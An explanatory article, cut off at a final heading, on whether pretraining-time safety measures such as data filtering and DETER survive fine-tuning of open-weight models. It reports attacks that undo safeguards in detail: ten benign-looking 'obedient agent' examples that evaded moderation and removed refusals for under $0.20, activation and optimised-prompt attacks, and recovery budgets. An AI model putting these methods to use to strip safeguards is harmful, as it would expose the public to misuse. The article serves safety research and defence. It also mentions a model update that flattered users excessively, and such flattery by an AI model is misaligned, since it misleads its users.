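# Does safety built in during pretraining survive fine-tuning of open base models?

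## Base models, later fine-tuning and what pretraining can change

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, the first stage of its training. During pretraining, a developer runs a very large amount of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, reports that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

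A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, because the web has pages of both kinds. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second stage, called post-training. They train it on example conversations, then reward good responses and penalise bad ones. Much of the safety behaviour that users see comes from post-training, especially the refusal of harmful requests.

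Some developers publish the weights of their base models, their finished assistants or, often, both. Anyone can then download the weights and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their choice. A safety measure in such a model does little good if a few hours of fine-tuning removes it. Researchers have therefore asked whether developers can build safety in during pretraining so that it survives later fine-tuning by others.

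### Why downloadable weights are a special case

A company that keeps its weights private serves the model through an API, an interface that passes requests to the company's own computers. The company can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw a version of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model people were downloading more than three million times a month, because it had released the weights and existing copies would keep working.

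A determined user can bypass the filters that ship with an open model by not running them. That leaves only whatever safety is in the weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore requires any safeguard trained into an open-weight model to survive adversarial fine-tuning.

Some closed models can be fine-tuned too, because some companies sell fine-tuning through their APIs. The customer uploads data, the company trains a private copy, and the customer never sees the weights. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2024) argued in a policy brief that this service brings the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Still, the company sees the training data and can reject it, mix in safety examples or test the result before anyone uses it. Those checks may be poor, but the company can't apply them at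 all when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

### Benign and adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is benign when the person doing it has harmless data and no wish to weaken the model's safety, as when a school trains a model on lesson material to make a homework helper. It is adversarial when the purpose is to restore or create something harmful. For example, a fraudster might train a downloaded model on phishing emails until it writes new ones without refusing.

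The two differ in intention, which can be hard to judge from the training data. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote ten training conversations with no harmful content. The conversations gave the model a new identity as an "absolutely obedient agent" and had it eagerly carry out innocent requests. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor a GPT-4 judge flagged the examples. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful responses to 87.3% of a set of harmful requests, up from none.

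The same experiments showed early on how fragile refusal training was. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 score the responses from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a post-trained open-weight model from Meta, the rate started at 0.3%. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it to 50%, and fine-tuning on a hundred raised it to 80%. The ten-example attack took five gradient steps, each of which updates the weights once on one batch of data. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuning on ten examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

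Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less severely. One pass over Alpaca, a common set of everyday instructions and answers, raised Llama-2's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the problem worse. Mixing refusals into the Alpaca data brought GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate down to around 20%, still well above the original 5.5%. The exact figures are less important than the pattern, since the models date from 2023 and an automated judge scored the responses. The pattern suggests that a school or a firm could weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

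Later defences aimed to do better, and some were designed specifically to resist fine-tuning. They include unlearning, which is training applied after pretraining to suppress knowledge the model already has. According to a survey by Casper and colleagues, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps, and the best have held for several hundred when other teams attacked them. Developers of a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands of examples. That gap is a reason for caution about any tamper-resistance figure that comes only from the team that built the safeguard.

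Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that a capability is generally extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. On their account, pretraining supplies capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training mostly makes them convenient to use. If so, the place to intervene is the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign when they are later modified.

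### Three ways to change the pretraining data

The simplest intervention is to take text out. Hazardous-data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training starts, in the hope that the model never learns it. Suppose the web crawl contains a page with this line:

> "We compared three laboratory methods for growing the pathogen to high concentrations."

A pretraining filter for biothreat material drops the pages it flags, and the model trains on other text instead. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), filtering used less than 1% of the training compute. Rathi and Radford filter more finely, hiding individual medical words and phrases and leaving the rest of the page in place.

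A second approach keeps the subject and changes how the text treats it. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, use data of this sort, which Maini and colleagues had built the year before. Another language model rewrites a harmful passage so that the useful facts remain and the text explains why acting on it would be wrong. A page of tips on getting into somebody else's email might come out like this:

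People who reuse passwords are easy to hack, but breaking into someone else's account is a crime and can expose the owner to fraud.

The most harmful pages become short conversations in which someone asks for help with the harmful act and gets a refusal that explains why. All of this is safety-oriented pretraining data, which the model trains on as ordinary text, mixed in with everything else, before any post-training.

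Conditional pretraining, the remaining approach, can leave the harmful wording as it was and attach a label. In the version that Sam and colleagues test, a special marker appears at random points throughout any passage judged harmful. With the marker written here as a word in capitals, the original email page might read:

> "Most people reuse an old password, UNSAFE so start with the one from their UNSAFE forum account."

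The model learns to predict the marker along with the words around it, and so learns which kinds of text tend to carry it. Whoever runs the model can then use software that considers several possible continuations as the model writes and discards those in which the marker is becoming likely. This steering depends on the cooperation of the person running the model, which is a serious problem for downloaded weights, though not for a model on a private server.

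### Missing knowledge and trained dispositions

These interventions have different aims. Filtering is meant to keep the model from learning certain facts, so that it can't supply them from its weights even when it doesn't refuse. Rewritten text, refusals and labels are meant to create a disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, such as declining a request or warning about a danger. Sam and colleagues' rewriting deliberately preserves the model's knowledge of harmful topics.

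What a model knows and whether it refuses can be completely independent. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the filtering experiment, points out that a model with no idea how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much use to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. Another model could be able to give full instructions but always decline. The two may look equally safe from the outside, but an attacker would have to find the missing material and teach it to the first model, while the second would only need a change in its tendency to refuse. The Llama-2 results show how little data that change can take.

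In the studies available to them, Casper and colleagues found durable effects where developers had filtered out whole fields of science or engineering, but not where the target was toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. Evidence about one kind of target therefore does not carry over to the other. Explaining the difference requires looking at the experimental results first.

### Measuring what survives

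Experimenters use three main measures. The first is test accuracy after a fixed attack budget. The researcher sets an amount of adversarial fine-tuning in advance (10,000 steps, say), carries it out, and then tests the model on the target domain, the subject it is not supposed to know. Guessing on four-option questions gives a score of about 25%, so a score near that suggests that the model still lacks the knowledge. The researcher also tests the retained domain, the subjects the model should still know, because a model that had become bad at everything would also score near 25% on the target domain.

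Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, is a suitable measure of a model's dispositions. A lower rate is safer. A base model does not reliably answer requests, so Sam and colleagues give theirs the beginning of a harmful text and see whether the model continues it. They measure again after instruction tuning, and again after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Because a model that refuses everything would score zero, they also check how often each model refuses harmless requests.

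Recovery cost asks how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to cancel the effect of filtering. Write *U* for the unfiltered baseline, a model of the same size and training budget that learned from the full data. Write *F*ₙ for the filtered model after fine-tuning on *n* tokens, and *S* for the score on a target-domain test where higher means more capable. Then:

**recovery cost = min { n : S(Fₙ) ≥ S(U) }**

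In words, it is the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens at which the filtered model does as well as its unfiltered baseline. Many studies use loss instead of a test score. Loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better and the inequality reverses. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) count tokens this way in *DETER*, a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a fixed budget. Suppose the baseline scores 60% and the filtered model 30%. The filtered model reaches 45% after 5 million tokens of fine-tuning and 60% after 20 million, so full recovery takes 20 million tokens. A researcher whose budget ran out at 5 million would correctly report that a 15-point gap had survived the attack, but a reader could easily think the gap was more permanent than it was.

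In practice, researchers test a model only at intervals, so they know only that recovery happened between two checks. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) therefore report a range in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, and convert it into computing operations and then into the dollar cost of renting chips. Dollar cost is probably the more informative measure, since a large number of tokens may cost very little to process. Neither measure includes the effort of obtaining the right training text.

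The result also depends on the attack. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, pick for each model the learning rate that gets an attacker to the baseline fastest, because a poorly tuned attack would make any safeguard look strong. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a recovery time holds only for the attacks it covers. A published recovery time is best read as the time taken by the fastest attack tried so far.

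Tamper resistance is therefore a matter of degree. Casper and colleagues assume that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make undoing it laborious. EleutherAI likewise counts its filtering as tamper-resistant if the model stays below the baseline after the attack, and does not expect the filtering to hold against unlimited good data.

### Why persistence needs a baseline

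Suppose a developer releases a model pretrained on filtered data, someone fine-tunes it on virology papers, and it then scores 35% on a virology exam. The score could mean that the filtering's effect survived fine-tuning. It could equally mean that the model is too small, or was trained too briefly, to learn much virology from any data. In that case, an unfiltered version might also have scored 35%, and the filter would have made no difference. A rise in the score after fine-tuning is just as ambiguous, because part of it may come from the model getting used to the style of the questions.

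To attribute a difference in scores to data filtering, researchers need a second model with the same architecture, size, settings and number of training tokens, pretrained on the full data. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model, and repeated a little of the filtered models' text so that the token counts matched. Each comparison model requires another pretraining run, and the expense helps explain why so many of the experiments use small models.

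Dispositions need the same care, but most post-training also includes refusal examples. If an assistant still refuses harmful requests after benign fine-tuning, the refusals may come from its pretraining or from the post-training that followed. To tell which, researchers have to give the twin the same post-training and fine-tuning, then compare the two models.

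## Adversarial fine-tuning of language models trained without biothreat text

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports the most direct test of filtering on real base models. They trained an unfiltered model and several filtered versions from scratch, then fine-tuned them on the kind of biology text the filters had removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The main models had no instruction tuning or refusal training, so low scores on a biology test could not come from refusals.

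The first 500 billion tokens came from an English-language collection of about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion were used for annealing, a final stage of pretraining on more specialised text. Half of this text was web pages the models had not yet seen, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia articles and sample tasks with answers. The researchers included more science than is usual at this stage so that the unfiltered baseline would know enough biology for filtering to make a visible difference. They trained only until the baseline answered half of a public biology benchmark correctly, and used the rest of their computing budget for filtered models.

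### How the filter chose what to remove

Filtering began with a keyword blocklist. The makers of the biology benchmark had also published a collection of 24,453 scientific papers they considered relevant to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, list technical terms from about 15,000 of these papers that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They then had the model check that each term was relevant to biological risk, and they dropped terms found mostly in general biology papers. That left 6,178 terms, including some broad ones such as "coronaviruses" and "bioinformatics".

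A program searched every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, which made up 91.58% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. This kind of search needs only ordinary processors, but it is crude. On a set of labelled test documents that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant.

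A classifier could then review the flagged documents. The researchers had fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate how likely a passage was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The classifier was meant to keep harmless pages that had been flagged for their wording, such as advice on covering a cough to avoid spreading pathogens. But the researchers set a very low threshold, removing a document if the classifier gave any part of it a probability above about 1%. The discarded pages included a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic.

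The two main filtered models differ in how much the researchers used the classifier. For the "strong filter" model, they skipped it and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in pretraining but ran the classifier on the annealing data and removed 4.96% of documents. They replaced the removed documents with ones the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same. The names are a little misleading, because both models were trained on identically filtered text for the first 500 billion tokens.

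Using both steps throughout would add 0.83% to training compute, and the weak filter added 0.61%. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurately the filters sorted the actual training data, because that would have meant labelling many documents by hand. They think the filters probably removed many harmless documents.

### Testing for the missing knowledge

The benchmark, WMDP-Bio, is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 four-option questions written by experts. As a proxy, it covers facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge, such as what a particular enzyme does when influenza viruses copy their genes. Researchers can therefore publish their data and results fairly freely, but a high score shows background knowledge and is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

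The benchmark can also be partly answered without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. When the researchers showed three other language models only the answer options, they scored between 50% and 55%. All three models answered 405 of the questions correctly this way, so the researchers set those aside and kept the other 868. The unfiltered baseline scored 73% on the discarded questions and 43% on the rest.

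Even a good multiple-choice question lets a model compare the options and rule some out, so O'Brien and colleagues added a cloze, or fill-in, version. The model gets only the question, and the researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as the next piece of text, corrected for length. The most probable answer counts as its choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076. Guessing still gives about 25%, but the score depends more on the model's knowledge.

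Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing practice questions, leaving the models less familiar with the multiple-choice format. To check, the researchers trained the baseline and the weak-filter model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they first filtered with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two percentage points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them stayed the same. Unfamiliarity with the format evidently did not cause the lower scores.

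For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's activations (the numbers passing through the network as it processes text) when the text concerns a forbidden subject, and leaves them mostly unchanged for other subjects. Earlier benchmarking had found circuit breaking to be the best available method for resisting tampering. A second version added latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand deliberate interference with its activations.

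The documentation for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the released baseline model, gives these scores from before any attack:

| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Baseline with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
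| Baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |

Filtering lowered the cloze scores to about chance. The multiple-choice scores fell by eight or nine points but stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, perhaps because the models could still eliminate some wrong answers. Filtering had little effect on general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the weak-filter model was within 0.1 points of the baseline, and the strong-filter model was 1.7 points below it.

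A much lighter filter produced more than half of the strong filter's drop in cloze score, although the strong filter discarded several times as much text. In this version, the researchers used the classifier throughout and removed only documents it gave a probability above 50%. These made up 0.94% of pretraining documents and 2.02% of annealing documents. The cloze score fell to 29.4%.

However, the baseline had little biothreat knowledge, and its cloze score was only 11 points better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, and it scored 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 46.3% on the cloze version. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model that is not very knowledgeable. With a stronger model, filtering would have more knowledge to keep out,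 and the model might also be better at inferring missing facts from the remaining text.

Judging by the table alone, circuit breaking looks at least as good as filtering. The difference appeared when the researchers started changing the weights.

### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 threat-related papers, going through the collection twice. This came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. According to their preprint, an attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. They attacked each model four times, twice by updating all its weights and twice by training a small set of added weights, and averaged the results.

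This attack was long compared with earlier ones. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tried to recover biological knowledge from language models by fine-tuning. The longest attack ran for 3,000 steps, and four of the studies used 20 steps or fewer.

Circuit breaking failed after a small amount of fine-tuning, which returned the model's score to the baseline's level. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that fine-tuning on the papers raised the WMDP-Bio scores of all the models, but that the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the baseline even at the end. They published the scores after the attack as curves, with no table of final values, so the direction of the result is clearer than the exact amount of knowledge regained.

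The baseline in those curves received the same fine-tuning and also improved. A filtered model could therefore stay below it and still exceed the baseline's score from before fine-tuning, which is the target in the earlier definition of recovery cost. The claim that filtering "resists" 10,000 steps means only that the filtered model still scored below the fine-tuned baseline at that point.

In an August 2025 University of Oxford press release, Casper went further, saying that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The rising scores don't support so strong a claim. The first author, O'Brien, has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the work could have been clearer about the risks.

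The attack was very strong in one respect, because the benchmark's questions were based on this same collection of papers. An attacker would seldom have training data so close to the test. O'Brien and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier rated most suspicious. With 150 million tokens of each, the papers raised scores more than the removed documents did, especially on the cloze test. The researchers expect that an attacker with all of the removed text would get better results than they got from this sample.

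The attack may have been too weak, because O'Brien and colleagues report a single learning rate for all the models, not one tuned to each. A stronger attack might have closed more of the gap in the same number of steps. They also say that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more, and that finding good training text may be harder for an attacker than running more steps.

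### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

To test benign fine-tuning, the researchers repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology papers.

Fine-tuning on general Wikipedia articles did not change the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, with or without latent adversarial training. This is probably the most informative comparison in the study. Such articles could hardly have taught the circuit-broken model so much specialist biology in so short a time. The knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the fine-tuning removed whatever was suppressing it. The filtered models had no similar suppressed knowledge to uncover.

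### Attacks through prompts and activations

People who have a model's weights can also alter its activations while it runs, without further training. O'Brien and colleagues calculated a disturbance that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly when added to its activations at several points in the network. They then applied it to the test questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test, but not on the cloze test.

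The researchers suspect that the disturbance made the models better at choosing among options in general, without teaching them any biology. This explanation fits the cloze result and the shortcuts already found in the benchmark, but they did not test it directly. Circuit breaking combined with latent adversarial training did better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of this attack but worse on the cloze version.

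The team tried two attacks that need no change to the model. The first put 16 example questions with correct answers in the prompt. Filtering helped against this attack, but less than circuit breaking did. The second began the prompt with a string of characters that a search procedure had optimised to draw out correct answers. Against this attack, filtering worked better on average than circuit breaking.

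Because the two defences have different weak points, the researchers also combined them. Filtered models with circuit breaking were more resistant to the example questions and to interference with activations than models with filtering alone, but at most slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. Circuit breaking is therefore useful in an open-weight model against someone who only writes prompts, but an attacker prepared to fine-tune can largely remove it, leaving only the protection from filtering.

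Another attempt to strengthen the filter failed. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the threat-related papers to fill them with errors, then mixed the results into the annealing data of a filtered model. One set of rewrites was meant to look plausible to a non-expert, and the other replaced the content with muddled school biology. The researchers hoped that a model with false beliefs about the subject would be even harder to teach than one with no beliefs about it. The false papers seemed to slow the fine-tuning attack slightly, but they often raised the model's WMDP-Bio score. The researchers suspect that the text taught the model enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better, and that errors introduced one paper at a time did not add up to any consistent false belief.

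### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

Filtering biothreat text out of the training data does not stop a model from using facts in its prompt that it never learned in training. When many AI systems search the web, the software finds a page and adds its text to the prompt, and the model answers from that text.

To measure the problem, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the threat-related papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts but very easy for anyone who had the abstract. They tested each model twice, once with only the questions (closed-book) and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book).

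The filtered model did little better than guessing on the closed-book test but came close to the baseline on the open-book test. Filtering had removed facts about one area of biology but left the model largely able to read about it. The small gap that remained on the open-book test may mean that some background knowledge still helps when reading a technical abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them do poorly on the open-book test, even though the prompt contained the answer, because the method disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models on the biology papers and then repeated the open-book test, no model withstood the combined attack, not even those with both defences. The earlier results would lead one to expect this, since fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstract then supplies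 the information that the filter removed.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without a language model, so the model probably adds little. This is a fair point about looking up facts, but it is less reassuring about papers that a novice could find and not understand, because language models are good at explaining difficult text. The test also made the attacker's task easier in one way, because the prompt always contained the right abstract. A real search would also return irrelevant and contradictory pages.

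The same property could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could train a model on filtered data and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users such as vetted vaccine researchers. With open weights, however, users can attach any documents they like.

### How far the results extend

These results all come from English-language, text-only models of one size, tested on one subject. They don't show whether a model ten or a hundred times larger would relearn the missing biology faster, or would need less of it to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues name larger and more capable models as a priority for future work. The results also should not be generalized to dispositions, because the team found that a small model trained on data filtered for harmful text was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than an unfiltered one.

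Four-option questions are only a proxy for real assistance with a biological weapon, which would involve planning, troubleshooting and laboratory skill that the questions don't measure. A filtered model's lower score suggests that it would be less helpful, but it is unknown how much less. The attack's training material was also a proxy, since it consisted of published papers rather than truly hazardous text, which might be harder for an attacker to collect. The researchers say it is not well understood how the effort of collecting such text relates to how well fine-tuning on it works.

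Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as the *Deep Ignorance* preprint. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. In the main comparison, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

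Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and filtering removed 2.9 of those. By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is loose because the models and questions were different.

The Anthropic study also shows that a filter is hard to judge before training a model on its output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate classifier on artificial test documents. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model. The team suggests that real web pages were too different from the artificial documents.

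Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models to see whether the knowledge came back. They list that as future work, along with testing how much of the knowledge a user could restore by putting information in the prompt.

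## How much further training restores filtered knowledge in language models

O'Brien and colleagues stopped their attack after a fixed amount of fine-tuning, when the filtered models were still below the baseline. Other researchers have kept training until the filtered model caught up, which lets them measure how much training recovery takes. This took about 100,000 tokens of medical text in one study and 85 million tokens of biology text in another. Much of the difference seems to come from how each team defined catching up.

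### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to filter out and biology as the closest subject to keep. They could train only small models, which can learn some medicine but not enough about weapons to measure. The two trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

Medical text was scattered widely through this collection. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, according to a token-level classifier. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in those were not medical. Filtering whole documents therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still misses a drug name on a page about something else.

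The researchers first labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's activations into thousands of features, some of which respond to a recognisable subject. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it weakly activated one and stood next to a medical token. Running this on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because the words on either side show whether "virus" means a pathogen or software.

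They then tried two ways of filtering, masking and removal. Suppose the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" as medical in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". With masking, the model reads the whole sentence but isn't trained to predict the marked words. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each marked token, so the model never sees the original words. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about catheters from reading the word. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

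Token filtering did less harm than document filtering to knowledge it wasn't meant to remove. Among 521-million-parameter models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at biology. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. After chat training, the model with masked tokens wrongly said that bullying, peer pressure and social media contribute to botulism.

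### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known result from this work is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine for the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The 7,000-fold figure does not measure how much computing an attacker would need to restore the knowledge.

Rathi and Radford took the filtered model's loss on medical text and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is the ratio between the two:

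**slowdown = C / C_b, where L_b(C_b) = L_f(C)**

Here *C* is the compute used to train the filtered model, *L_f* is the filtered models' medical loss, *L_b* is that of the unfiltered models, and *C_b* is the smaller amount of compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss. The researchers trained larger models on proportionally more text, so compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count. By that estimate, the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model matched one with about 330 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered models' loss curve below that size.

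The ratio is also large because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the baseline's loss follows a power law, *L_b* = *kC*^(−α), then:

**slowdown = (L_f / L_b)^(1/α), with both losses taken at compute C**

If α were 0.05, a filtered model whose loss is 19% higher than the baseline's would have a slowdown of about 30-fold, and one whose loss is 56% higher would have a slowdown of about 7,000-fold.

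A filtered model can therefore have a huge slowdown and still recover the missing knowledge with little further training. The unfiltered 22-million-parameter model that matches it on medical text is also bad at everything else. The filtered model is fluent and knows a fair amount of biology, so fine-tuning only has to supply the missing medical knowledge. Pretraining also mixes small amounts of medical text with every other subject, whereas an attacker can train on medical text alone. The slowdown measures how much medical knowledge the model lacks at release, and is a poor guide to how fast the model can learn it.

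### Recovery after token filtering

Rathi and Radford measured recovery separately, by fine-tuning each model on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until its loss on such papers matched the baseline's. For comparison, they used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), a common unlearning method. RMU trains a finished model to move its activations on the target subject towards a random direction while keeping those on other text about the same.

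At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge took 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. Before this fine-tuning, the RMU model had seemed by far the safest, with a loss on medical text three times that of the token-removal model. Most of that advantage disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps, much as the protection from circuit breaking did in *Deep Ignorance*.

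By these figures, removal was nearly nine times as durable as document filtering, although its slowdown was more than 200 times as large (7,000 compared with 30).

### Training against the removed documents

Filtering normally discards the documents it removes. Glarou and Jaggi use some of them as negative examples instead, in a method they call DETER. The method they use is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step, so the model gets worse at predicting the text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

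**ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇L(retained text)**

**suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)**

The weights are *θ*, the learning rate is *η*, and *c* sets the strength of the suppression. Glarou and Jaggi first filtered out the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. They then took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps, using the most strongly medical quarter of the removed text. The suppression steps add about 2% to the compute.

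Gradient ascent is often considered a poor unlearning method because it tends to damage the whole model. Here, ordinary pretraining continues between suppression steps and can repair the damage to other subjects. In a 521-million-parameter model, spreading gradient ascent through pretraining raised the further training needed to recover the filtered knowledge to 13.5 times the amount needed after filtering alone. Applying it to the same documents after pretraining raised that amount to only 1.06 times.

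The largest models had 1.03 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 20.6 billion tokens. The table's middle columns show the change in loss from the unfiltered baseline before any fine-tuning. Lower numbers are better for general text and biology, while higher numbers for medicine mean more suppression.

| Safeguard | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover |
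|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering (removal) | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with DETER | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Recovery took 20 times as much training with DETER as with document filtering, but still very little. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the document-filtered model caught up in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51. Those 51 steps would take one Nvidia H100 chip on the order of a minute, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts of training are small in absolute terms.

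The ranking also differs from Rathi and Radford's. RMU did better than document filtering because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a model already trained on document-filtered data. Token removal's advantage over document filtering was about twofold, down from nearly ninefold in Rathi and Radford's results. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter, set to catch 99% of medical documents even though more than half of what it removed was not medical. Rathi and Radford set theirs to balance misses against false alarms.

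DETER did moderate harm to performance on other subjects. Loss on general text barely changed, and performance on biology fell more than under document filtering but less than under token filtering or RMU. This depended on Glarou and Jaggi keeping two sets of the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, one for ordinary steps and one for suppression. When a 113-million-parameter model used one set for both, its loss on biology abstracts rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57, and the model was no harder to retrain.

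Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began, keeping the number of suppression steps the same. Starting later made recovery harder. At 521 million parameters, the model needed 16 times as many tokens to recover as with filtering alone if suppression started 60% of the way through pretraining, and 13.5 times as many if it started at the beginning. But the late start harmed performance on biology more (+1.02 against +0.70). Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training has not yet separated medicine from neighbouring subjects, and that larger models may separate them sooner. By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective, by the slowdown measure, when medical tokens were masked only after the first 40% of pretraining.

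### Confining knowledge to removable parts

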